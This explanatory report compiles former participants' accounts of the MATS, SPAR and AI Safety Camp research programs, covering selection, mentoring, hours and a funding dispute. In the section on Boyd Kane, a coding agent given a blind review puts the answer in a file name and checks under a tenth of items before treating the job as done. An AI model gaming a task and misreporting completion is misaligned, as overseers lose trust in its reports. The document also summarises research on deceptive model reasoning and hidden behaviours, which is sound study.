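# What former participants say about MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp

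## The three programs and who writes about them

MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp are research programs for people who want to start working on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Each program runs in rounds of about three months, in which newcomers work on a research project under someone with more experience. MATS is full-time, pays its participants and covers their housing in Berkeley or London. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are unpaid and run online, so people can fit them around a job or a degree.

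Some former participants have published accounts of their time in these programs, describing how much help they got, what they would do differently, and whether they got a job afterward. Anyone deciding whether to apply will want to read these accounts, and will need to know how much the writers differ from other participants.

### The programs

MATS started in late 2021 and is now an independent nonprofit. Early accounts call it SERI MATS. The acronym long stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but Ryan Kidd, the program's co-founder and chief executive, now says it stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. MATS used to call its participants "scholars" and now calls them "fellows". It counts 631 alumni. MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort, its largest yet, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, then added an autumn cohort to run three a year.

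The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. MATS's *Summer 2026* page asks for 40 hours a week, in person where possible, and places most fellows in Berkeley and some in London. For winter 2027, MATS pays $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. It also provides up to $16,000 a month in the technical streams for compute, the rented computing power used to run experiments. A stream is the group of fellows who work under one mentor or a small set of mentors. The mentors are researchers at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind or nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with planning, obstacles and careers. Fellows hand in a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end.

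A fellow's experience depends heavily on the stream, so truthful accounts from the same cohort can have little in common. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, offers its fellows an hour a week with a mentor, often two or three, and has them spend perhaps a quarter of their time with its other researchers. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. In the "megastream", run by a group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood and elsewhere, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before being assigned to projects in week two.

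After the twelve-week main program, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months of paid research, at $7,680 a month for the winter 2027 cohort. Selection depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far. MATS reported in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue, and that the extension makes up around 60% of the time people spend in the program.

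SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is run by Kairos, an organisation that works to grow the AI safety field. Mentees work remotely, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, up from just over 80 the previous fall. Mentees receive no stipend, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (Mikhail, 2026), a forum guide to the order in which to try such programs. SPAR's call for mentors, *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, asks for 2 to 10 hours a week and research experience like that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so a mentor may have been a beginner quite recently. The work a mentee has to produce depends on the project. The round ends with a Demo Day, which people from AI safety organisations attend.

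Mikhail calls AI Safety Camp the "oldest and most established" of the part-time programs. Its 11th edition ran from January to April 2026. Applicants chose among 27 public projects, and the camp expected 10 hours a week from everyone, plus weekly meetings. In 2024 the minimum was five hours. Erik Leklem, a member of one of the 11th edition's teams, described his team's project in a comment on the camp's fundraiser for a 12th edition.

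The camp has research leads (it now calls them "project leads") rather than mentors in the MATS sense. Each lead proposes a project, picks the team and works on the project with them. A person can qualify as a lead with one year of a PhD or an earlier round of the camp or MATS. When applications opened, the organisers had no money for stipends and said any grant that came later would go only to participants in low-income countries.

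AI Safety Camp's projects vary more than those at MATS or SPAR. The 2026 list runs from "probes", simple classifiers that monitor an AI model for worrying behaviour, to a channel of short videos and local organising for Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. The 2025 teams had three to 23 members. They produced papers and a course on legal liability, and one team spent three months handing out flyers in San Francisco.

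### How hard it is to get in

Mikhail places SPAR and AI Safety Camp one step below MATS on the path to a research job, and expects most people to need several part-time programs before they produce a first strong result. The acceptance rates fit that order, though they are less precise than they appear.

According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in fall 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR uses these numbers to urge people to apply widely, which is sensible, but someone who sends in eight applications may also be better prepared than someone who sends one. The odds on any single application are poor. If every application had the same independent chance, a 20% success rate over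 four applications would mean a little over 5% for each.

Mikhail puts the acceptance rate for MATS in summer 2026 at about 5%. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026 published outside MATS's own site, gives similar figures: about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, with about 63 more people on a waiting list. Kidd had earlier put the rate at about 15%, so either the competition has grown a lot or the two figures are based on different ways of counting applicants. The only information on AI Safety Camp's selectivity is Mikhail's judgement, given without a number, that it is more selective than SPAR.

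A low acceptance rate does not show that the selection finds the best people. In the unsigned analysis, what applicants submitted explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they then did. Accidents also affect selection. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes a rejection from every SPAR project, after which two surprised mentors got in touch. Someone had apparently misunderstood how the selection worked, and a conversation with Kairos resolved the problem. yeedrag puts the overall acceptance rate for that round at around 18%.

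### What counts as an alumni retrospective

An alumni retrospective is a former participant's account of what it was like to take part in a program and what came of it, written on their own initiative and under their own name or handle. These accounts tend to appear on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that many people in AI safety read. The writer decides what to include, including whether to mention failures.

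Organisers also use the word "retrospective". MATS used it as the title of its evaluation of the April to July 2024 extension, which draws on a survey at the end and further surveys and interviews about five months later. The evaluation covers a cohort of 36, which no single alum could do, and found that 75% had published their results in some form. But MATS both ran the program and wrote the questions, and a percentage doesn't show what happened to the people whose projects collapsed. The same caution applies to the average score of 9.4 out of 10 that MATS reported from its fellows in January 2026.

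Programs also print testimonials, and in one case the same person has written both a testimonial and a retrospective. On MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the software engineer Jay Bailey calls the program "an excellent environment to get productive work done". In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, from around the start of 2024, Bailey reports not having got much done there. The two texts may both be honest. Both credit MATS with useful contacts and a good deal of learning, but the home page has no room for the rest of Bailey's account, and MATS chooses whose testimonials to print.

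Other accounts cover the application process. One applicant, yeedrag, logged 22 hours on a MATS application that ended without an offer, and describes the forms and work tests. Such accounts are useful because they include people the programs turned down, which few others do, but they don't cover what happens after admission.

### Who writes, and who does not

In May 2026, Boyd Kane could not find a recent account by a MATS alum, and gives this as the reason for writing *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026). One person's search is weak evidence that such accounts are rare, but Kane had just spent three months among the fellows and on the program's Slack, and was well placed to hear of one. Even a dozen retrospectives would cover fewer than 2% of the 631 alumni.

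The small sample is a bigger problem because it wasn't chosen at random. The obvious worry is survivorship bias, since people who succeeded are more visible than people who did not. In the comments under Bailey's post, one reader wrote that without accounts like this one, people see the nice paper and never the experiments that failed. Bailey replied that this was the main reason for writing the post. Someone whose own year had gone "a little off the rails" could compare it with Bailey's and see that it had not yet gone worse. Bailey added that impressive results get more attention, so readers mistake the average of the work they see for the average of the work people do.

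Yet Bailey's post also ends with a job in the field, on the British government's AI task force. Bailey's rule was roughly to leave the field after failing to find a job and failing twice to get funding, but Bailey never had to apply it. Someone who did leave would have little reason to write for a forum of people still in the field, and a reader would not know what name to search for. Alumni who found work are easy to trace because MATS prints most testimonials beside the name of an employer or of an organisation the alum founded. The program's alumni survey has a similar bias, according to the unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions, because it is voluntary and attracts the more successful alumni.

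The need for references is another reason to read these accounts with caution. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. MATS contacts some applicants' references, and in the unsigned analysis a reference from an AI safety organisation was the kind most strongly linked to getting in. Kane expects a mentor's recommendation to help a job application far more than applying through the company's own portal. An alum who writes that a mentor was never there, or that a program wasted three months, may be criticising the person a future employer will call. Kane published while still on the extension, before the job search, and Bailey published after accepting an offer. Neither post seems timid, and neither writer mentions holding anything back. But people with the harshest criticism have the most to lose by publishing it, and it is impossible to know how many posts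 went unwritten for that reason.

Even a candid writer sees only part of a program. Kane first gave a figure for the hours most fellows worked, then talked to more of them and added a footnote saying that most disagreed and thought Kane worked longer hours than average. The programs also change faster than people write about them. Kane credits much of the good experience to Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue where the cohort worked, but notes in the same post that future cohorts will not be there.

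## Three accounts of MATS, 2022 to 2026

Jay Bailey, James Chua and Boyd Kane all came to MATS with little or no research experience. Chua and Kane each produced a paper there and think highly of the program, while Bailey feels he got little done. They had different mentors in different years, so a reader can't tell from comparing them why their results differed. But all three describe their decisions in enough detail to show how they spent their time.

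### Jay Bailey

MATS lists Bailey under its summer 2022 cohort, but he almost certainly took part in the next one, in winter 2022–23. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, written days after he was invited to Berkeley, Bailey wonders what FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in November 2022, will mean for future funding. He also dates a decision he made around the end of the program to two weeks before GPT-4's release in March 2023. *SERI MATS Program*, the announcement of the winter round, names all four mentors who appear in his story.

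Bailey had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, including 18 months at Amazon, and then spent five months studying machine learning and mathematics on a grant. He writes in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* that his goal was to get into MATS, when it should have been to do good research in a particular subfield. So he applied to a wide range of mentors who might take him, and Owain Evans and Beth Barnes accepted him. His cohort included at least three PhD students from top-20 universities, which he found a little intimidating.

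Barnes worked on evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do dangerous things. Bailey saw no good account of how they would reduce the risk from AI. He reasoned that a frightening demonstration would achieve nothing if governments and AI companies ignored it. Evans worked on aligning language models. Bailey doubted that this addressed the hardest problems, but he thought it could be useful if language models became human-level AI, so he chose Evans. He didn't discuss the choice with either of them. Barnes's team was already evaluating GPT-4, and Bailey thinks that knowing one company took such tests seriously could have changed his mind.

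Evans had a list of team projects for his participants, but the projects weren't ready when they arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another participant tested whether chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers, made GPT-3 better at deception. It did, and they wrote up the result in a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish it because he feared it would help make AI more capable. Bailey thought the danger was small but agreed, and afterwards felt less inclined to start things on his own. He doesn't hold this against Evans. He writes that the experiment could just as easily have failed, and that he should have been able to cope with that. About a year later he felt free to describe the idea, because Apollo Research, a safety lab, had shown an improved version at the British government's AI Safety Summit.

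Bailey also spent much of his time on mathematics, his weak side. The people around him wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, and he tried to learn the skills this seemed to require, although he was never going to catch up with people who had competed in the Maths Olympiad. He already had some of this ambition before he got to Berkeley. In an earlier post, he planned to build a "world-class foundation in basic mathematics" and quoted a remark by John Wentworth, another MATS mentor, that anyone who hasn't solved alignment doesn't know enough linear algebra. But he also wrote that he had needed much less mathematics than he expected to start on machine learning, and that his first choice of career was research engineer. He still spent much of his time in Berkeley on mathematics, despite this good evidence of where his strengths lay.

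Back in Australia, Bailey took up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. He applied to MATS again, this time only to Neel Nanda, who works in that field. The selection included a two-week research sprint in pairs. Bailey's teammate was younger, very able, and already had a project in mind. Because of their time zones, the teammate worked first each day, and Bailey was always a day behind. After a week the teammate suggested that they each continue alone. Bailey had no idea how to continue and gave up a couple of days later, while the teammate went on to get in. Bailey now calls the split the best thing that could have happened, because if they had succeeded together, he would have been committed to two months of work he wasn't suited to.

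Bailey had already accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project with Joseph Bloom, whom he had met through MATS. He struggled to put in the hours and thought he had a general productivity problem. Later he realised that he didn't know how to start, and that he was putting off asking Bloom for information because he thought a smarter person wouldn't need it. In the end, Bloom gave him engineering tasks that Bloom wanted done but hadn't got round to, and this worked.

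Bailey explains the arrangement with comparative advantage, the economic idea that people should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. If Bloom does research five times as fast as Bailey and engineering twice as fast, an hour of engineering by Bailey saves Bloom half an hour. In that time Bloom can do research that would take Bailey two and a half hours, so the project gains more than if Bailey had spent his hour on research. This holds only if the engineering is necessary and quick to explain, so Bailey took on many small tasks. Bloom did almost all the analysis in their final write-up, and Bailey made or improved many of the figures. Bailey later returned to evaluations, the field he had turned down, and found a job in it.

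### James Chua

Chua quit his job as a machine-learning engineer to join the summer 2023 cohort under Ethan Perez. He continued through the extension until about March 2024, when the team submitted its paper.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) is about one way a model's written reasoning can mislead. If a user hints at a favoured answer, the model may switch to that answer and then justify it without mentioning the hint. Chua and colleagues compiled a dataset of nine such biases and trained models to reason the same way whether or not the biasing cue was present. Three of the seven authors were MATS fellows.

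Chua hadn't expected soft skills to be a big part of what he learned, but most of his account is about them. He learned several from Scholar Support, the MATS staff who coached participants. One was to test a plan by imagining that it had failed. If he meant to finish a draft by Friday, he would ask himself whether he'd be surprised to find it unfinished on Saturday. Usually he wouldn't have been, and the question helped him spot what he needed to deal with first. The coaches also helped him with procrastination, which he traced to one part of him wanting to do a task while another part thought it was dumb. Letting the two parts argue it out made the paper easier to write.

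Chua's rule for research was to do the smallest thing that would change his beliefs the most. Perez gave him the example of a team that wants to know whether fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples) will produce some behaviour. The team can first put a few examples into the prompt and see whether the model picks up the pattern. That is much faster and gives an early clue to whether the training is worth trying, though a model that fails to learn from a handful of examples in a prompt may still learn from thousands in training. By the end, Chua says, he could tell which experiments Perez would want to see.

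Weekly meetings with Perez were built around slides, and Chua's were poor at first. In advice to others working with Perez, Chua says that a set initially took him two or three days, including time to get criticism from collaborators and run more experiments in response. He suggests showing the slides to random people over lunch, because if they can follow them, Perez probably will too.

Chua's account contains almost no criticism of MATS. His best argument for the program is the paper, since he was outside academia, had never published, and struggles to think how else he would have got the chance. The soft skills are a weaker argument, because a good manager in an ordinary job might have taught him some of them.

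### Boyd Kane

Kane came to MATS in January 2026 from South Africa, where there were probably no more than ten people in AI safety. He had no PhD and no formal research experience, and had never used a GPU, the type of chip that AI models run on. His mentors were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, who call their stream Team Shard.

The stream's week centered on Thursday morning, when Kane and his teammate had just under an hour to present their experiments and plan the next ones. Kane found this extremely useful but often "a little soul-crushing", as when he learned that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. He had thought of himself as fast and ambitious, but his mentors showed him he could be much more so.

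Kane spent about five of the twelve weeks running small trial experiments to find a project. As far as he could tell, most teams took two weeks at most. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes the resulting method for finding behaviours that a model shows only in situations its testers don't think to try. An auditor trains the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small random share of the trainable parameters change. Under this restriction, a model that already shows the behaviour in some situations tends to pick it up, while a model without it struggles.

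One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of its parameters could change, it reached 64% of the score for this behaviour that it reached when all of them could. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was zero. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor must already have examples of the behaviour, that nobody knows how often the method gives a wrong answer, and that they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

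According to Kane, MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week. He and his teammate asked for another $3,000, which brought the pair's total to about $27,000 over twelve weeks. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning, a costlier method based on trial and error, used more than $40,000 each. Kane had assumed that he could pay for this kind of research from his own salary, but now thinks that serious work needs funding.

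The experiments reported in Kane's paper took about 541 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $3,000 even at $5 an hour. Presumably much of the rest of the money paid for exploration, failed runs and other services. Kane wrote in his retrospective that papers should report the computing used for early experiments as well as for final results, but his own paper reports only the latter.

He also learned to spend the budget faster. At first he ran experiments overnight. Then he noticed that 32 GPUs for half an hour cost the same as two GPUs for eight hours, so he could get several rounds of results in a day.

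Supervising the work was harder to speed up. Kane used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for all his programming. He tried running four serious experiments at once, each with its own agent, but every one had a critical logical flaw because he couldn't keep them all in his head. He settled on two, plus an occasional small task. The agents wrote working code quickly but made careless scientific mistakes. When Kane asked for a blind review, in which a second agent had to guess what behaviour a dataset showed, Claude would put the name of the behaviour in the file name. It would also check fewer than a tenth of the items and treat the job as done. Kane was using the models of early 2026 and expected his advice on them to become outdated quickly.

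Other people saved Kane more time than any tool did. Twice he had a good idea that someone else was already working on, and both times he found out from other fellows at dinner. The work wasn't secret, but it probably wasn't online either. This benefit is hard to get remotely, and Kane says he mourns his earlier self, who thought he could do good research without a network.

### Working hours and "war mode"

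Kane usually worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks. He first estimated that fellows in general worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some at weekends, but most of them disputed this. His own hours were far above the 40 a week that MATS asks for, and are best read as one person's choice. He found them surprisingly sustainable, and gives MATS much of the credit for taking chores off his hands. For example, it paid for lunch and dinner deliveries at $25 a meal. Left to himself, he would have cooked.

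Kane uses the term "war mode" to describe what he saw in many people at MATS, especially the mentors from Anthropic. They worked extremely hard, seemingly not for money or promotion, and had lost interest in things like wandering around a bookshop or seeing people they used to get along with. He calls them "the serious people", almost certainly in admiration, though he allows that others might describe them differently.

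Some readers were less keen. One doubted that anyone could keep this up for years, even if human-level AI arrives between 2027 and 2030. The same reader worried that war mode would make it hard for people to ask whether their work was good to do at all, a question that matters most for safety staff at a leading AI company. Kane replied that he might be misreading these people's attitude, since he had worked with few of them in person and only briefly, but that he would be somewhat surprised if he were. Another reader warned that people who always do what looks most urgent can lose sight of the bigger picture.

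One reader defended the long hours by pointing to the mathematician Paul Erdős and to scientists generally, many of whom work very hard because they like it. This reader argued that burnout comes from doing work one doesn't enjoy out of guilt, social pressure or the need for a salary, and that the sprint may be short anyway. But another reader, who recognised war mode from their own life, felt that every day off was a trade-off they might come to regret, and worried more about physical burnout. Someone else had looked into burnout among wartime spies and code breakers, remembered finding a great sense of purpose and lots of stress, and thought the question needed proper study.

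The Erdős reply may be right about people who love research, but it only answers the worry about burnout. It doesn't answer the worry that a person can enjoy every hour of a project that isn't worth doing. Bailey's year shows how much that matters. He had dismissed evaluations because he thought nobody in power would pay attention to them, and within a year governments and AI companies did. Noticing this probably did more for him than longer hours would have. Kane's mentors did question his experiments every Thursday, but that is different from asking whether to work at a particular company. Twelve weeks with meals delivered also can't show what someone can sustain for years.

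### Choosing a mentor and a project

Kane strongly recommends applying to several streams, even for people who don't think they are a great match. Bailey applied widely and regrets it, partly because he ended up with work that didn't excite him. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who got in during 2026 with no machine-learning experience, advises against applying to too many streams and favors a few good applications. But eight of this person's nine applications were rejected, and a shorter list might have left out the successful one.

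Applying widely seems sensible for anyone who can't predict which mentor will say yes. Bailey's more avoidable mistake was choosing between two offers without asking either mentor what they were working on. Applicants can also decline offers. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* recounts interviews with twelve mentors in 2024, five offers, and a decision to go elsewhere.

Bailey and Kane both spent part of the program without a project, but Kane benefited much more from the time. His mentors encouraged him to test ideas and criticized them every week. Bailey was waiting for Evans's projects, and the one idea he pursued in the meantime was shelved. Chua doesn't say how his team chose its project.

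The three also judge MATS over very different lengths of time. Chua's paper took about nine months and Kane's came out ten months after he started, both with the help of the extension. Bailey was judging a program that gave him two months in Berkeley. Chua and Kane might have sounded more like Bailey if they had written up their results after two months.

### Research managers

Bailey never mentions Scholar Support, the coaching team, although MATS's *Winter 2023* page says it began with what was almost certainly his cohort. A coach might have asked why a software engineer was spending his days on mathematics. Chua got a lot from the same team a few months later, but he may have been unusual. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, participants valued the support at $3,705 on average, but the median was only $750, so a minority must have found it far more useful than the rest did. The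 following winter MATS turned the team into research managers, which *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* lists among the main changes of that round.

Cameron, a research manager in London in 2025, describes the job in *About my Job*. Cameron met each participant for half an hour every week and spent about an hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts or helping with a job application. Cameron also tried to challenge participants' plans and theories of change. This didn't come naturally, but too much support and too little criticism early on can lead someone to run uninformative experiments. A manager doesn't always need to understand the research in depth to do this. With some participants, though, the relationship was little more than a weekly progress check.

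Kane thinks of research managers as life coaches who specialise in research, and found them surprisingly helpful. His own manager, Bryce Woodworth, organised the team's meetings and co-authored the paper.

Managers matter more when mentors have little time, and how much time mentors have varies. Turner and Cloud advertise a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes with each participant, plus a team lunch, and contrast this with streams that offer a half-hour call with a remote mentor. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by another member of the London staff, also gives half an hour as the default and says the manager handles everything except the research. MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour, so it is worth asking each mentor how much time they offer.

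The same post criticises MATS more sharply than Chua's or Kane's account does. Its author enjoys the job and likes most of the organisation's stated values, such as transparent reasoning and a focus on impact, but thinks most or all of the staff fall short of them and have too little incentive to do better. The author sent colleagues a detailed memo on what should change, but chose not to publish the details.

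## Part-time and remote: accounts of SPAR and AI Safety Camp

SPAR and AI Safety Camp are part-time and remote, so project leaders, who may never have managed anyone before, must get results from people who see little of each other. James Lucassen, who supervised SPAR projects in two consecutive rounds in 2024, has described in detail how hard he found this. AI Safety Camp has a larger public record, partly because it keeps running short of money and its alumni have argued publicly about whether it deserves more funding.

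### Leading a team at SPAR

Before joining SPAR, Lucassen spent a year on contract at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers most other approaches to AI safety hopeless. When the work ended in September 2023, he gave himself until the end of the month to decide whether MIRI was right. He missed the deadline, didn't set another, and got less and less done over the next two months. In January he put the question aside and went to London for ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering. He found a project there by explaining his half-formed ideas to the other participants, and a researcher at Apollo Research spent a weekend helping him build a first version.

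Lucassen advertised the project behind *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) to SPAR applicants in February 2024. The project was about reflective stability, which is roughly whether an AI would keep its good behaviour after thinking about its own goals. He spent a few hours on a plan and an application, interviewed some of the applicants, and ended up with four mentees better qualified than he had expected.

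He wanted the team to finish one experiment before starting the next, because he was afraid of reaching the deadline with three experiments each 80% done. But the mentees had little time and little contact with each other, and he couldn't find enough for all of them to do. Much of their time went unused until he gave up and let them work in parallel.

After that, the mentees often had to wait for Lucassen, whose job was now to give them direction and think through the design of the experiments. He kept avoiding questions that might have shown a large piece of work was useless, or that needed long, tedious planning, so the team carried on for far too long with broken assumptions or without a detailed plan. Lucassen partly blames the autumn he spent on MIRI's question, which had left him with "a bit of an allergy" to sitting down and thinking. He wanted to write code and stay in touch with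 reality, but he now points out that data is no use until someone has thought about it.

The team also lost weeks to tweaking the same code and rerunning slightly different versions of the same experiments. The project was meant to produce a number describing how a language model plans, but small changes to a prompt's wording could change the result, and checking the measurements took a lot of work. Lucassen concluded that showing a model can do something is much easier than measuring how much it does it. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues published a paper under the project's title in August 2024.

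Lucassen's one complaint about SPAR is that it makes changing direction harder. A mentor commits to a three-month plan with a deadline for results. He also felt he should include every mentee's work in the final write-up, which made him reluctant to drop anything. He guesses that he could have done slightly better research with more freedom. Still, he thinks SPAR is probably right to accept this restriction, because it has to judge mentors' plans in advance, protect mentees from bad experiences, and build up a record of finished projects. A mentee whose work is dropped in week eight has little to show for two months of evenings, even if dropping it was right for the research.

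In the summer round he gave each mentee a separate line of work from the start. He had a clearer plan, focused on the next milestone, and thinks he avoided awkward questions less often, though he says fewer may have come up. He was surprised by how much he had improved in one round, and highly recommends SPAR to people in the position he was in. He also found a job in AI security during that round.

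Lucassen writes as a mentor and doesn't report what his first four mentees thought of the weeks when he had too little for them to do. His account shows what SPAR's fairly low bar for mentors can mean in practice. Cameron, the MATS research manager, saw challenging a weak plan as part of the job. Lucassen doesn't mention anyone doing that for him, and he needed it most when he was avoiding the question himself.

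### What mentees say

What is publicly known about mentees' experience of SPAR comes mainly from short testimonials that the program chose to publish. On its site, Noah, who worked on economic risks from advanced AI, praises a mentor who was "in the trenches with us from the beginning" and kept making time for individual calls while starting a new job. Harry calls the program the "foot in the door" that people need when moving into research. Greta got an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the program and says the experience no doubt helped.

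The people in the testimonials may well be right about their own cases, but none of them had an absent mentor or a failed project. SPAR also reports that most of its projects lead to a paper or preprint co-authored by mentees, and that many mentees arrive with no research experience. Authorship is worth having, but it doesn't show how much a mentee learned in five hours a week, or what happened to teammates who stopped turning up.

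In *Deco's Quick takes*, Deco explains why a program like SPAR might be the wrong choice. Deco was changing careers and working through ARENA's materials alone, and SPAR seemed like the perfect next step. While filling in the application, Deco realised they were applying for the wrong reasons, and worried about giving three months to one project when there was still so much to explore.

### What AI Safety Camp is for

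In early 2022 the independent alignment researcher Charlie Steiner interviewed some of AI Safety Camp's participants and mentors. Before the interviews, he thought the camp's value was about 35% signalling (giving people something to show employers), 25% the research itself and 15% learning. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (Steiner, 2022), he revised this to 35% testing whether research suits a person, 30% signalling and 15% the research. These percentages are one interviewer's impressions, and he doesn't say how many people he spoke to.

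The participants liked their projects but weren't very ambitious about them. They had roughly a hundred hours and wanted to make something they could be proud of. The most valuable thing they learned was often about themselves. Some decided alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner counts as a success. Most participants had already spent a year or more thinking about AI alignment, usually through independent study and local groups, and knew a fair amount of machine learning.

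He was surprised that participants got little from their mentors. Most mentors put in few hours, so the teams made their own decisions and used the mentor for occasional advice and to proofread the final report. He had also expected people to miss meeting in person, but they tended to think they would prefer working online, although they hadn't tried both. An alum of an early in-person camp has since argued for meeting in person. The alum valued the camp for its "hero licence", the encouragement to believe that one is allowed to work on the problem, which perhaps a quarter of the cohort needed. The alum guesses that this works 20 times better face to face.

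Remmelt Ellen, the camp's coordinator, replied that Steiner's new weighting matched his own impression of the first five editions. He added that contacts had mattered a lot for some alumni's careers, and that a few very good or very bad experiences could outweigh everything else. His example of a bad one was someone crossing another person's boundaries at a party with alcohol where the organisers fail to keep watch. For future in-person camps, he wanted research to count for 35% and testing fit for only 15%. He also said that teams used to choose a topic and then look for a mentor, but in 2022 they applied to work on a problem that a mentor had picked. He reported that three mentors had been a little negative about this change and three somewhat to very positive, and that at least half the teams had departed from their mentors' plans.

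A 61-year-old novelist with a doctorate in symbolic AI also replied. The novelist had joined a team designing a tabletop role-playing game about alignment, and came away with friends, contacts and the feeling of knowing much less about the subject than before. This was unlikely to lead to a research career, which the novelist didn't want, so an evaluation that counts new researchers would not include this participant. The novelist planned to write about the problem for people outside the field, including in the next novel.

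### The funding dispute of January 2024

In January 2024 the camp was running its ninth edition without funding. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors (2024) warned that they couldn't afford to run another edition unfunded. They had offers of $7,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, but would lose them unless they raised another $21,000. The discussion that followed is the best public record of what alumni thought of the camp, though the people who wrote in it knew their answers might affect whether the camp survived.

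Thomas Kwa was the first to argue against the camp. Kwa had heard from colleagues that it used to be good, but thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining to fund it. Kwa argued that MATS was now more prestigious and would attract the best people. Kwa also noted that only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop, although the previous edition alone had 52 participants. Kwa doubted Ellen's judgement of research because Ellen kept sharing an outside writer's arguments that AI can never be made safe, which Kwa considered almost certainly crankery.

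Lucius Bushnaq, posting as "Laplace", gave the strongest testimony for the camp. He had attended in 2022, called it fantastic, and had just donated €5,000. The project he began there was essentially still going at Apollo Research, and he thought there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without it. He thought that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had been to one of the camps. He also argued that the rate of papers had hardly fallen, since the list had only eight entries since 2018. This is a fair point, because six papers in the first four years and two in the next two are too few to show a trend.

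Bushnaq's case is persuasive because he can trace one project from the camp to his job. The number of his colleagues who attended is weaker evidence. The field was small at the time, so many people who were going to enter it anyway would have passed through the camp. Apollo's two co-founders were also alumni, and people often hire those they already know.

One of those founders, Marius Hobbhahn, also defended the camp, but less warmly. The 2021–22 edition had influenced Hobbhahn's decision to go deeper into AI safety, though MATS later had more effect. Hobbhahn thought the camp's projects were probably worse than those at MATS, but also that the camp cost about one-fiftieth as much. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant, which she put at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed at $50,000 for MATS. On those figures, MATS costs 17 to 83 times as much.

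Other participants reported more modest benefits. Peter Barnett, a 2021 participant, found the camp somewhat useful for getting started. Barnett expected it to do good overall but worried that its projects on advocacy against AI development would make people in AI safety look careless. A participant called branperr used the camp to test whether policy research was the right choice and found that it wasn't, while branperr's research partner became a professional researcher. The pair's story fits Steiner's account of the camp better than Bushnaq's story does.

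Another former team member objected to how Kwa judged the research. Kwa had compared a post from the camp with one of Kwa's own, assuming that the camp's team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs. The team member estimated 12 to 15 person-weeks, since people worked about ten hours a week, and said the team spent much of that time learning the subject. The team member was satisfied with what they had learned but had found it difficult to do research part-time.

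Oliver Habryka assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for AI safety work. He felt good about the fund's past grants to the camp, but almost none of the people and projects lined up for the 2023 edition excited him, and he thought the research leads were markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against funding. He did not think the success of earlier camps was much evidence about a camp with different leads.

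This matters because Bushnaq, Hobbhahn and Barnett had all attended before the change. Bushnaq's edition had many established mentors, while a lead in the new format could be unknown. Steiner's interviews suggest that losing the famous mentors might not hurt much, as participants had got little from them. But Steiner mostly heard from teams that chose their own projects, and a weak lead hurts a team more when the lead proposes and runs the project. Bushnaq had glanced at the projects for the 2024 edition and was surprised to find them no worse than those of his own year. But he hadn't paid much attention to the 2023 edition, the one Habryka had assessed, so both could be right.

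Linsefors answered that the camp wasn't trying to be MATS. She would recommend MATS to anyone who could get in, but said it depended on a few well-known mentors and so couldn't grow to take everyone worth training. She argued that anyone who thinks only MATS-style programs are worth running must believe that only the most talented people matter and that MATS never turns any of them away. She wasn't sure the first belief was false, but she thought the second was absurd, and noted that some camp participants later got into MATS. The camp also took people who couldn't leave a job for three months.

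On inexperienced leads, Linsefors said that running a project is easier than mentoring someone in general. The organisers helped leads write their plans and required them to work on the project themselves. She accepted any reasonable plan if the lead could explain how it might reduce AI risk and it wasn't too likely to do harm. She wrote that participants were adults and could judge from the plan whether a project was worth their time.

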